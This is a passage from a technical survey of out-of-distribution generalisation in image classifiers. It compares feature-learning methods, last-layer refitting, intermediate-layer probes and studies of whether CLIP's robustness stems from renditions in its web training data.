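On Camelyon17, by contrast, an ordinary head did about as well as IRM on frozen Bonsai features. But more variety can make a representation worse. Adding a third discovery round lowered the head's accuracy from 78.2 to 72.9 per cent. The third network scored only 61.8 per cent by itself, compared with 73.2 for the second, and the distilled network had to fit its weaker features into the same space.

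Zhang and colleagues also froze ordinary ERM features and trained other heads on them using slides from the training hospitals. These heads reached only about 70 per cent. The researchers cite this as evidence against Rosenfeld and colleagues' claim that ERM may already learn enough features for OOD generalisation. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because there may be a better head that training on those slides doesn't find.

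### Features that ERM learns, but learns poorly

A less extreme version of the argument holds that ERM learns the reliable features but gives them too small a role. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) develop this version for a simplified two-layer network in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Each image contains a reliable feature, which matches the label equally often in every domain, and an unreliable one, whose match with the label varies between domains. They prove that ERM strengthens both, and that the unreliable feature grows faster throughout training if it predicts the training labels better.

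In Colored MNIST, for example, if each feature is 1 or −1, the initial push on its weight is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ for shape and $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$ for colour. A linear classifier trained with the usual loss learns weights of about 1.10 on shape and 1.73 on colour. It uses both cues, but follows colour whenever they disagree.

The theory also explains why IRM depends heavily on the features learned before it is applied. With a strong penalty and random starting weights, IRM suppresses both features. If ERM has already learned the reliable feature well, a step of IRM strengthens it and weakens the unreliable one, but if ERM has hardly learned the reliable feature, the same step weakens it further. IRM can therefore select among existing features but, in this model, can't create a reliable feature that is missing.

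Chen and colleagues propose *Feature Augmented Training* (FeAT) to supply better features. It resembles Bonsai but keeps improving the same features instead of starting again. After each round, FeAT separates the images that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. The next round trains the features and a new head on the misclassified images. A second loss term penalizes changes to the features that make the old heads perform worse on images they had classified correctly.

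This second term also helps a developer decide when to stop. On Colored MNIST, accuracy with reversed colours was 11 per cent after one round, 71 after two and 10 after three. In the third round, accuracy on the images to be retained also fell, from 88 to 44 per cent. The developer could see that drop in the training data, without labels from the test domain.

Chen and colleagues then compared ERM, Bonsai and FeAT on datasets from WILDS, first using ordinary heads. For three of the image datasets, they also fitted new heads to the frozen features, using labelled images from outside the training distribution. In Camelyon17, these included images from the test hospital.

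| Test and score | Labels used for the head | ERM | Bonsai | FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | Training hospitals | 74.3 | 74.0 | 77.8 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | Test hospital included | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | Training set | 33.6 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| Satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | OOD validation set | 42.0 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
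| iWildCam, macro F1 | Training cameras | 28.2 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | Validation cameras | 23.2 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| Cell images, accuracy | Training set | 30.2 | 24.2 | 30.7 |

With ordinary heads, FeAT was noticeably ahead of ERM on only one of these image datasets, Camelyon17, and its lead of 3.5 points there was smaller than the variation between ERM runs. It did better on a dataset of online comments, where it led by 12.6 points in accuracy on the worst group. Bonsai did no better than ERM on Camelyon17, although it had led by over 11 points in its inventors' tests, and it did much worse on the cell images. Chen and colleagues gave the methods about equal amounts of training in most cases, which may have been too little for Bonsai's separate phases. A gain that depends so much on the training schedule is weak evidence that ERM's features generally lack something important.

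Zhang and Bottou judge a representation by the best head under the new distribution, and the new heads for Camelyon17 come closest to testing that definition. With labels from the test hospital, ERM's features supported 95 per cent accuracy, about what networks usually reach at the hospitals they trained on, so Bonsai and FeAT could add almost nothing. On this test, the features were wide enough, and most of the drop came from a head that used them badly. Richer features might still help a developer who has no labels from the new hospital, by making ordinary training more likely to give weight to a cue that works there.

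## The case that the features suffice and the final layer fails

On Camelyon17, ERM's features supported 95 per cent accuracy at a new hospital once the head was trained with labels from that hospital. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski had already conjectured in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) that this pattern is widespread. In their view, a network that misclassifies pencil drawings has often learned features that separate drawn dogs from drawn cats, but its head combines them badly. If so, researchers designing new ways to train whole networks may be working on the wrong part, since finding a better head is much simpler and takes less computation.

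### Refitting only the head

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the features separately from the head on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, using DomainBed's code. With the sketches of PACS as the test domain, for example, the procedure was:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on the photographs, paintings and cartoons. Try five random combinations of settings and keep the network that does best on validation images from these three domains.
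2. Discard the head and freeze all the other layers.
3. Fit a new linear head to the frozen features, using labelled images from all four domains, including sketches.
4. Test the result on other sketches, which played no part in the earlier steps.

Rosenfeld and colleagues call the third step "cheating", because a developer facing an unseen domain has no labelled images from it. For comparison, they also trained a whole network on all four domains, which removes the distribution shift.

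The new head beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. It usually came close to the network whose layers were all trained on all the domains, and sometimes did better. On a few domains it was about 5 per cent behind. Even there, the features may contain enough information, because a linear head gives only a lower bound on how well a classifier could do with them.

A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its head, which might be enough for a linear classifier to learn almost any task. To check this, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted heads to the pretrained network's features before any fine-tuning, giving them the same access to the test domain. These heads had just as many features but did not reliably do well. So fine-tuning on photographs, paintings and cartoons had made the features more useful for sketches, which the network had not yet seen in this task. The pattern held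 with fewer features, although large reductions shrank the new head's advantage.

All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and most were then trained on three or more domains. The experiment is therefore little evidence about a network trained from random weights on a single style of image, whose features could well be narrower.

### DARE and its whitening step

A developer without test labels still has to find a good final layer. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose *domain-adjusted regression* (DARE) for this. They treat the frozen features in each domain as a stretched and shifted version of the same underlying features, and assume that the label depends on those underlying features in the same way in every domain.

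Suppose the underlying features are outline $a$ and fur $b$, and an image shows a dog if $a + b > 0$. The network outputs $(2a, b)$ for photographs and $(a, 2b)$ for paintings. The best weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$ for photographs and $(2, 1)$ for paintings, so no single final layer is best for both. If $a$ and $b$ each have a standard deviation of 1 in both domains, dividing each output by its standard deviation within its own domain gives $(a, b)$ in both, and the weights $(1, 1)$ are right for both.

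*Whitening* does the same for many correlated features at once. If $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance matrix of the features in domain $e$, multiplying the features by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$ makes them uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. DARE then looks for a matrix $\beta$, with one column of weights per class, that solves

$$\min_\beta \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\ell\big(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2}\phi(x),\, y\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{softmax}\big(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big) = \tfrac{1}{k}\mathbf{1} \ \text{ for every } e$$

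where $\mu_e$ is the average of the features in domain $e$, $k$ is the number of classes, and the softmax function turns class scores into probabilities. The constraint makes the head give every class the same probability at the average point of each training domain. It therefore stops the head from using directions in which the domains' averages differ, in the hope that the unknown average of the test domain won't affect its answers either.

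The covariance of the test domain is also unknown, so DARE uses the average of the training domains' whitening matrices. This average was close to the test domain's own matrix for 11 of the 12 test domains in PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, with a relative squared error below 0.1. For the sketches in PACS, the error was 0.22. A developer with unlabelled sketches could estimate the correct matrix directly.

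Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under their model, DARE has the lowest possible worst-case loss. The guarantee holds for any amount of change in directions where the training averages already differ, but only for limited change in new directions. A style unlike any in the training set could exceed that limit.

They then compared several ways of fitting a head to the same frozen features without test labels. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy, averaged over the domains of each collection. Reweighted ERM gives less weight to images from larger domains.

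| Method for the head | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 40.1 |
| Reweighted ERM | 67.0 | 84.0 | 78.1 | 41.9 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 84.1 | 77.6 | 42.0 |
| DARE | 69.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 42.4 |

DARE scored about three points higher than ERM on Office-Home and one point higher on PACS, but did no better than ERM on VLCS. On DomainNet, simple reweighting achieved most of DARE's gain. These improvements are small next to the 10 to 15 per cent gained with labels from the test domain.

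On VLCS, whitening brought the best heads for different domains closer together, as intended, but accuracy on the held-out domain didn't improve. The heads' average cosine similarity rose from about 0.27 to about 0.65 (identical directions would give 1). Aligning the heads helps only if the shared head also suits the new domain.

### Datasets with a known shortcut

Evidence also comes from datasets with a known shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied Waterbirds, whose makers pasted photographs of land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a land bird on water or a water bird on land.

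Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), trains a network with ERM as usual and then replaces its head. They fit the new head on a small held-out set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common, so the background no longer helps predict the bird. Because this set is small compared with the number of features, they add a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, and average the heads fit on ten random balanced subsets.

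*Worst-group accuracy* is the network's accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut where it scores lowest. Mean accuracy weights each combination by its share of the training set. The table also includes CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
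|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| ERM with a new head (DFR) | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

Changing only the final layer did about as well as Group DRO, which trains the whole network using a shortcut label for every training image. Both methods lost some accuracy on the combinations that are common in training.

Kirichenko and colleagues also checked what the networks had learned, without refitting anything, by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. An ERM network trained on the usual Waterbirds mix then scored 93.7 per cent on its worst group, compared with 94.7 for a network trained on balanced backgrounds. A network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background scored 94.0 per cent on grey but only 38.4 per cent with the original backgrounds. This network had learned to recognise birds well,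 but it followed the background when bird and background disagreed.

Networks trained instead to name the background used the bird as a shortcut, so the bias is not specific to backgrounds. Their worst-group accuracy was 77.4 per cent, and it rose to 93.1 per cent when the researchers removed the birds.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether methods such as Group DRO improve the features or only the final layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 per cent for ERM and 90.6 for Group DRO, but 91.1 and 90.0 after they refitted both final layers on balanced data. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. The best Group DRO networks also gained nothing from a new final layer, except on satellite images, where the test set was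 newer than the training set. Group DRO therefore seems to work mainly by learning a better final layer.

Weight decay harmed transfer to new classes in Zhang and Bottou's experiments, but on CelebA it appeared to help until the heads were refitted. Networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy with their original heads, about five points below the best setting, but the highest with refitted heads. Weight decay had helped the head rely less on gender but had not improved the features.

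### When the evidence from shortcuts is weaker

Features learned from other images can work well on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues trained only a new final layer on balanced Waterbirds images, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without fine-tuning the rest of the network. The model reached 88.2 per cent worst-group accuracy, compared with 92.9 after fine-tuning. A larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet reached 94.0 per cent without fine-tuning and 94.3 with it. Many of the Waterbirds species are classes in that bigger collection, so the network had already learned the features needed for the task. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a main test of how well a method learns features.

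Training improved the features on the other image datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. But a new head rarely helped much on the X-rays, where the shortcut is the chest drain present in most treated cases of collapsed lung. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original head already weighted the features correctly. The features may also not separate the untreated cases well, in which case no head would help.

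ERM can also fail to learn the reliable feature at all. Kirichenko and colleagues used images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in every training image, a new head classified the vehicles only about as well as one fitted to a network trained on digits alone, which got 61 per cent (guessing would get 50). When the digit mismatched the label in just 1 per cent of the training images, a new head did almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. A few counterexamples were enough for ERM to learn the vehicle features, though its own head still relied mostly on digits.

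The difficulty of the reliable cue also mattered. When the bottom half showed a handwritten 7 or 9 instead of a vehicle, a new head reached about 99 per cent accuracy, even though the simple digit above it always matched the label in training. The case for good features is therefore weakest when a shortcut never fails in training and is much easier to learn than the reliable cue.

Worst-group accuracy can overstate what a new head achieves. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions, some of which show a patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell substantially, and overall accuracy fell slightly. A head that classifies more lesions as malignant would produce much the same result. Researchers have to report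 the accuracy of every group to show that a new head uses the features better.

### Using the features of earlier layers

These experiments all use the last representation before the head. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, froze networks that others had trained and fitted a linear classifier to each earlier layer as well. They kept the layer with the best accuracy on OOD validation images and ignored the layers after it. An earlier layer contains at least as much information about the image as a later one computed from it, but that information may be harder or easier for a linear classifier to use.

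The table shows how many percentage points the best earlier layer gained over the last representation. The classifiers in the middle column learned only from ID images. Those in the right-hand column learned from a large set of labelled OOD images, and the networks there were ResNets.

| Test | Gain with ID training images | Gain with OOD training images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 7.7 | |
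| CelebA, worst group | 26.0 | |
| MultiCelebA (several shortcuts), worst group | 25.2 | 6.3 |
| Colored MNIST | about 7 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, damaged images | 2 to 5 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged images | 1 to 3 | 1.6 |
| Silhouettes and shape–texture conflicts | about 2 | |
| ImageNet-A | 0.9 | |
| ImageNet-R | 0.3 | |

Earlier layers helped most when the training data contained a shortcut. On CelebA, a classifier that used earlier layers and never trained on balanced data reached 82.0 per cent accuracy in the worst group, compared with 56.0 per cent from the last representation. Earlier layers gave almost no gain on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. Transformers also gained less from them than ResNets did when the classifiers trained on OOD images, with changes between −0.2 and 1.3 points.

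The gain on Waterbirds seems to arise because the reliable cue is easier to find in earlier layers. With balanced training data, classifiers using the last two representations of a ResNet-50 reached almost identical worst-group accuracy, 93.9 and 94.0 per cent, so both representations contained what a classifier needed. When the classifiers learned only from the original training images, they reached 79.4 per cent with the last representation and 86.7 per cent with the one before it.

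To explain this, Uselis and Oh compared the distances between training and test images of the same group, such as blond men. In the last representation, test images from rare groups were unusually far from their group's training images. In earlier layers, they were about as close to the training images as those images were to one another. One likely cause is that the final layers memorise the few training examples of a rare group. A head then learns where those particular images lie, which is a poor guide to where new ones will lie.

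Uselis and Oh call the results with ID training images "zero-shot", but they used labelled OOD images to choose the layer and settings. As with DomainBed's oracle, this can raise the chosen classifier's score. Luck in choosing among a few layers is unlikely to produce the 26-point gain on CelebA, but it could easily account for the 0.3-point gain on ImageNet-R.

The layer that best separates unseen classes varies between networks. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, fine-tuned six pretrained networks on 15 classes and measured how well each layer separated five classes left out of fine-tuning. They used CIFAR-100 photographs, where the unseen classes were kinds of flower, and Chinese calligraphy, where each class was an artist. The transformer ViT separated unseen classes best in its early layers, while Swin, another transformer,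 did so only in its final stage. The best layer was usually the same for both datasets, which suggests that it depends mostly on the network's design.

Accuracy on the familiar classes didn't predict these results. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, ViT classified 97 per cent of familiar-class images correctly and Swin 95 per cent. Linear probes trained on 500 labelled images of the unseen flowers reached 90 per cent on ViT's best layer but only 67 per cent on Swin's. Like many of Zhang and Bottou's experiments, this is only indirect evidence about familiar classes in a new style.

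### What a head with test labels can prove

A head fitted on labelled sketches shows that the network's features contain enough information to classify sketches, but not that a developer with only photographs, paintings and cartoons could have found that head. Many heads fit the training images about equally well, and those images may give no reason to prefer the one that works on sketches, just as nothing favoured outline over texture in the earlier two-feature example.

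Whether the features "suffice" is therefore partly a matter of definition. They may suffice for someone with labels from the new domain but not for someone without them. Zhang and colleagues meant sufficing without those labels when they disputed the claim using heads fitted only on Camelyon17's training hospitals.

Features can also contribute to errors even when a perfect head exists. If a network had features for outline and none for texture, ERM could not rely on texture. On Waterbirds, for example, the last two layers were equally good with balanced labels but seven points apart without them. Better features could therefore reduce errors in a new domain by making the right head easier to find, without adding information.

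Rosenfeld and colleagues can reply that they meant the experiment as a diagnosis. Researchers had often assumed that networks fail in new domains because they never learn the right features. If that were true on these datasets, a new final layer would have helped little. The control with pretrained features also shows that the new layer did not succeed just because it had many features and some labels.

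The diagnosis is useful to a developer who can get some labels. A hospital may be able to label enough slides to fit a final layer but not enough to train a whole network. Refitting the layer also takes little computation. Kirichenko and colleagues did it for an ImageNet network on 1.2 million images in minutes on one graphics processor, once they had computed the features.

The required labels are also easier to obtain when the shortcut is known than in domain generalisation. Waterbirds already contains some birds on the wrong background, so a developer can hold out a balanced set without collecting images from a new domain. The developer has to keep this set out of the network's training data, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that heads refitted on images from the training set did significantly worse. The method also requires knowing the shortcut, which is rarely possible for a hospital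 or camera that the developer has never seen.

The reply therefore holds for the claim that the features contain much of the necessary information. It is harder to show that training could find the right final layer unaided, and the best direct evidence for that is the modest gain from DARE.

### Splitting the shortfall between the head and the features

Three accuracies on the same target images allow a rough division of the blame. Let $A_{\text{orig}}$ be the accuracy of the original network, $A_{\text{head}}$ its accuracy after refitting the head on labelled target images, and $A_{\text{full}}$ the accuracy of a network trained in full on such images. Then

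$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{orig}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{head}} - A_{\text{orig}})}_{\text{head's share}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{head}})}_{\text{features' share}}$$

On the DomainBed collections, the head accounted for roughly 10 to 15 points of the shortfall, if the best existing methods stand in for the original head. The features usually accounted for close to zero, and for about 5 points on a few domains. Even if the features accounted for 5 points on a domain where the head accounted for only 10, the head would still be responsible for two thirds of the shortfall. Some domains don't fit these general figures. On the photographs in PACS, for example, there is almost no shortfall to explain.

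For BREEDS, the calculation can use the ResNet-50 results of Santurkar and colleagues, who retrained the last layer on the test subtypes. Because the subtypes were split at random, accuracy on the training subtypes can stand in for the accuracy that full training on the test subtypes would give. The shares below are in percentage points.

| Test | Original head | Refitted head | Stand-in for full training | Head's share | Features' share |
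|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| ENTITY-30 | 51.2 | 77.6 | 89.3 | 26.4 | 11.7 |
| LIVING-17 | 58.2 | 86.0 | 92.4 | 27.8 | 6.4 |
| NON-LIVING-26 | 41.8 | 76.6 | 88.1 | 34.8 | 11.5 |

The head accounts for more of the shortfall than the features do in every test, but the features' share still ranges from 19 per cent on LIVING-17 to 42 per cent on ENTITY-13. ENTITY-13 has the broadest superclasses, such as "garment", and a network may need different features for garments it has never seen. The features' share is larger on these BREEDS tests than on DomainBed, perhaps because features transfer less well to new subtypes than to new styles. Pretraining may also explain the difference, since the DomainBed networks learned from ImageNet before training on the training domains, while the BREEDS networks learned only from the training subtypes.

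On Waterbirds, the final layer accounts for the whole shortfall. Refitting it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above the 91.9 per cent reached by training the full network on a version with balanced backgrounds. On Camelyon17, a new final layer also closed almost all of the gap.

A large share for the head doesn't always mean that the original head weighted good features badly. If the new domain has different class proportions or a different labelling rule, as VLCS may, the new head learns those too. The calculation is also misleading when the original head does worse than guessing. In the images with a digit above a vehicle, worst-group accuracy was 0 per cent when the digit had always matched the label in training. A new head that guessed at random would have gained 50 points, all counted towards the head's share.

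The preference for texture over shape comes mostly from the features. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often a ResNet-50 classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. It did so 21.4 per cent of the time after ordinary ImageNet training, 34.0 per cent with a new final layer fitted on stylised images, and 81.4 per cent when the whole network was trained on stylised images. Refitting the final layer thus produced only about a fifth of the change that full training did.

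## Whether web-scale training solves the problem or hides it

Most of the networks in that dispute learned from ImageNet or smaller collections, which contain few drawings. Another approach is to train on so many images that drawings become familiar. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned web images and lost far less accuracy on sketches and paintings than earlier networks. It may have learned to recognise objects in styles it had never seen, or its training images may have included plenty of sketches and paintings.

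### How CLIP learns and classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP to match images with their captions. One network turns each image into a vector, called an *embedding*, and a second network does the same for each caption. Training takes $N$ pairs at a time (32,768 for CLIP) and compares every image with every caption. If $u_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ the embedding of caption $j$, both scaled to length one, their similarity score is

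$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i\cdot v_j}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a number that training also adjusts. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions, and the second is small when each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. This *contrastive* loss needs no fixed list of classes, so Radford and colleagues could use whatever text accompanied an image online.

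To classify images, a user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses the caption whose embedding is closest to that of the image. Suppose a pencil drawing has a similarity $u\cdot v$ of 0.25 with the dog caption and 0.22 with the cat caption. Dividing by $\tau = 0.01$, the smallest value Radford and colleagues allowed, gives scores of 25 and 22, and CLIP assigns "dog" a probability of 95 per cent. The caption embeddings take the place of the weights $w_k$ in an ordinary head, as *Generative Models* (2026) also explains. This is called *zero-shot* classification because CLIP gets its head without training on any labelled images from the task.

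### Why the scores looked like a solution

Zero-shot CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Radford and colleagues also tested it on seven collections that differ from ImageNet, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on these collections by up to 75 per cent. Even on ImageNetV2, where years of work on training methods had barely narrowed the gap, CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 points, compared with 12 for most ImageNet networks.

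A plausible reason is that a zero-shot classifier, unlike a network trained on ImageNet, cannot learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet. But Radford and colleagues warn that CLIP can still use shortcuts that appear in both its training images and the test images.

They then froze the features of their best model and fitted a linear head on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent on ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared. Most of that loss comes from how the measure works, since a network with 85.4 per cent on ImageNet is expected to do much better elsewhere than one with 76. But accuracy on renditions did fall slightly, and the new head caused this, because the features had not changed. The head built from captions suited paintings and sketches better than the one fitted on photographs.

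Part of CLIP's advantage also came from its flexible class names. An ImageNet network has no class for "person", so on one video collection researchers had to pool its scores for classes such as baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers, while CLIP could use the word "person" directly. Writing new captions for each collection raised average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on the few collections whose classes match ImageNet's poorly.

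CLIP read printed text in images well but classified only 88 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, which is worse than a linear classifier applied directly to the pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training set and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the weak generalisation of deep networks and instead relies on its training set being varied enough to make every test image familiar.

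### What causes the robustness

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways that might explain its effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the use of language in training, the use of captions at test time and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because adding more of the same kind only moves a network along the same line relating standard to out-of-distribution accuracy.

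To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural captions. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs that came from the website Flickr. They then trained some networks on the captions with CLIP's method and others on the class labels. The caption-trained networks followed roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet networks, so captions alone had not made them more robust. However, the best of them got only 31.5 per cent on ImageNet and 2.7 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch, so a difference on sketches would be hard to see.

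In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million captioned Flickr images from the YFCC collection, without using any of the text. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and fine-tuned the network on the resulting labels. This network performed as well as a CLIP model trained on the same images, although it had no language model. Effective robustness rose substantially only when the training images changed. Fang and colleagues concluded that language helps indirectly, because captions let developers use varied images that nobody has labelled.

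This result could arise because varied photographs produce features that carry over to drawings, or because the web images include enough drawings to make the test familiar.

### Removing close matches to the test images

The most obvious worry is that the training set included the test images. Radford and colleagues looked for duplicates in 35 test collections and found a median overlap of 2.2 per cent. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest gain they detected was 0.6 points.

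A training image can also be very similar to a test image without being a copy. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied this with LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images that researchers use to train their own versions of CLIP. They measured how similar two images were by comparing their CLIP embeddings, which reflect both content and style. CLIP got 35 per cent of the ImageNet-Sketch images right when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69 per cent when it contained a duplicate. That difference alone doesn't show that the duplicates helped, since a clear, conventional drawing is probably both easier to recognise and more likely to appear on many websites.

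The researchers therefore retrained CLIP after removing images from LAION-200M, a version of the collection without internal duplicates. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a drawing of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the drawing was above 0.6. The test images were then no more similar to LAION than to ImageNet.

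CLIP's accuracy fell only slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches cannot fully explain its performance and that some other property of LAION must matter.

Their other experiments suggest that this property might be the presence of many drawings, whatever their subject. When they removed at least 50 million of the images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy on the sketches fell much faster than when they removed the same number at random, probably because this removed most of the drawings in the collection. The main experiment deleted far fewer images. Even after they removed close matches to six test collections, 187 million of the 200 million images remained. Deleting a drawing of one violin leaves thousands of drawings of other things.

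### Removing the style

*Domain contamination* occurs when the training data contains images in the supposedly unseen style, even if none are duplicates of test images. To measure its effect, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) set out to remove every drawing, painting and other rendition from CLIP's training data.

The researchers classed a picture as *natural* if it keeps the fine texture of objects, as photographs and realistic computer graphics do, and as a *rendition* if the texture is flat or simplified, as in most sketches, cartoons and paintings. They classed collages, pictures that consist mainly of text and other unclear cases as *ambiguous*. One researcher then labelled 19,000 LAION images, and two others relabelled 3,000 of them. The majority label agreed with the original in 93 per cent of cases.

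The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to all of LAION-200M. They set the thresholds so that 98 per cent of the validation images a classifier accepted as natural (or as renditions) really were. At these thresholds, they had to discard almost two thirds of the collection as uncertain, which left 57 million images in LAION-Natural and 16 million in LAION-Rendition.

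The classifiers also showed that many renditions had survived the earlier removal of close matches. At the strict thresholds, renditions make up at least 7.9 per cent of LAION-200M and at least 6.4 per cent of the set left after the 2023 study removed images similar to the six test collections. ImageNet's training set contains far fewer, an estimated 0.4 to 1.2 per cent, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 images.

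The test collections also mixed natural images with renditions. In samples of 1,000 images, 101 of DomainNet's "paintings" were natural images and 111 of its "real" pictures were renditions. A network's score on paintings can therefore partly reflect its accuracy on natural images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the same classifiers to make cleaned versions of the tests, which reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to about 16,000.

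They trained the same CLIP model from random weights on four sets of 57 million images each. One was LAION-Natural. For two others, they replaced 13 million and 16 million of LAION-Natural's images with renditions. The fourth was a random sample of LAION-200M. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, over five collections of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Natural, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Natural, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
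|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million renditions mixed in | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million renditions mixed in | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests by more than half. Accuracy on natural images hardly changed, so the network trained on LAION-Natural was not worse in general. Cleaning the tests lowered that network's score on renditions by about four points, presumably because it had been classifying the stray photographs correctly. The other networks' scores changed little.

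Comparing LAION-Natural with the random sample does not isolate the effect of renditions, because LAION-Natural also lacks ambiguous images. These make up a quarter to nearly two thirds of the random sample, depending on the threshold. The mixed sets avoid this problem because they contain only images that the classifiers accepted as natural or as renditions. They also raised accuracy to about 41 per cent, so the renditions themselves must account for most of the difference.

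Relatively few renditions seem to be enough. By the researchers' estimates, the random sample contained between 4.5 and 8 million, yet it did almost as well as the set with 13 million. In further experiments, networks trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Natural images therefore do teach CLIP something useful for drawings, but less efficiently than drawings do. (The paper is inconsistent about the best mixture. One passage gives a ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, and a figure caption gives 1:1 to 3:1.)

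Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of OOD generalisation. That is partly right for renditions. Much of CLIP's accuracy on them came from training on renditions, though researchers had credited it to transfer to a new style. But the network trained without renditions still showed weak transfer, getting 17.81 per cent right on tests with 200 to 1,000 classes, where guessing would get at most 0.5 per cent.

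Their results also show that renditions don't explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION images, so its advantage over ImageNet networks there didn't depend on drawings. The advantage may come from better features, or from web photographs that show objects from the kinds of odd angles and in the kinds of unusual places that these tests include. To find out which, researchers would have to remove those photographs as well, and they are much harder to define than drawings.

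All the models were CLIP ViT-B/32, a small transformer, and the largest training set had 57 million images, a seventh as many as the original CLIP used. The researchers expect the result to hold for larger sets because the ratio between the two accuracies stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. This is reasonable, but a much larger model trained on billions of photographs could behave differently. The strict definition of "natural" limits how much data is available to test this.

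### Held-out styles and held-out combinations

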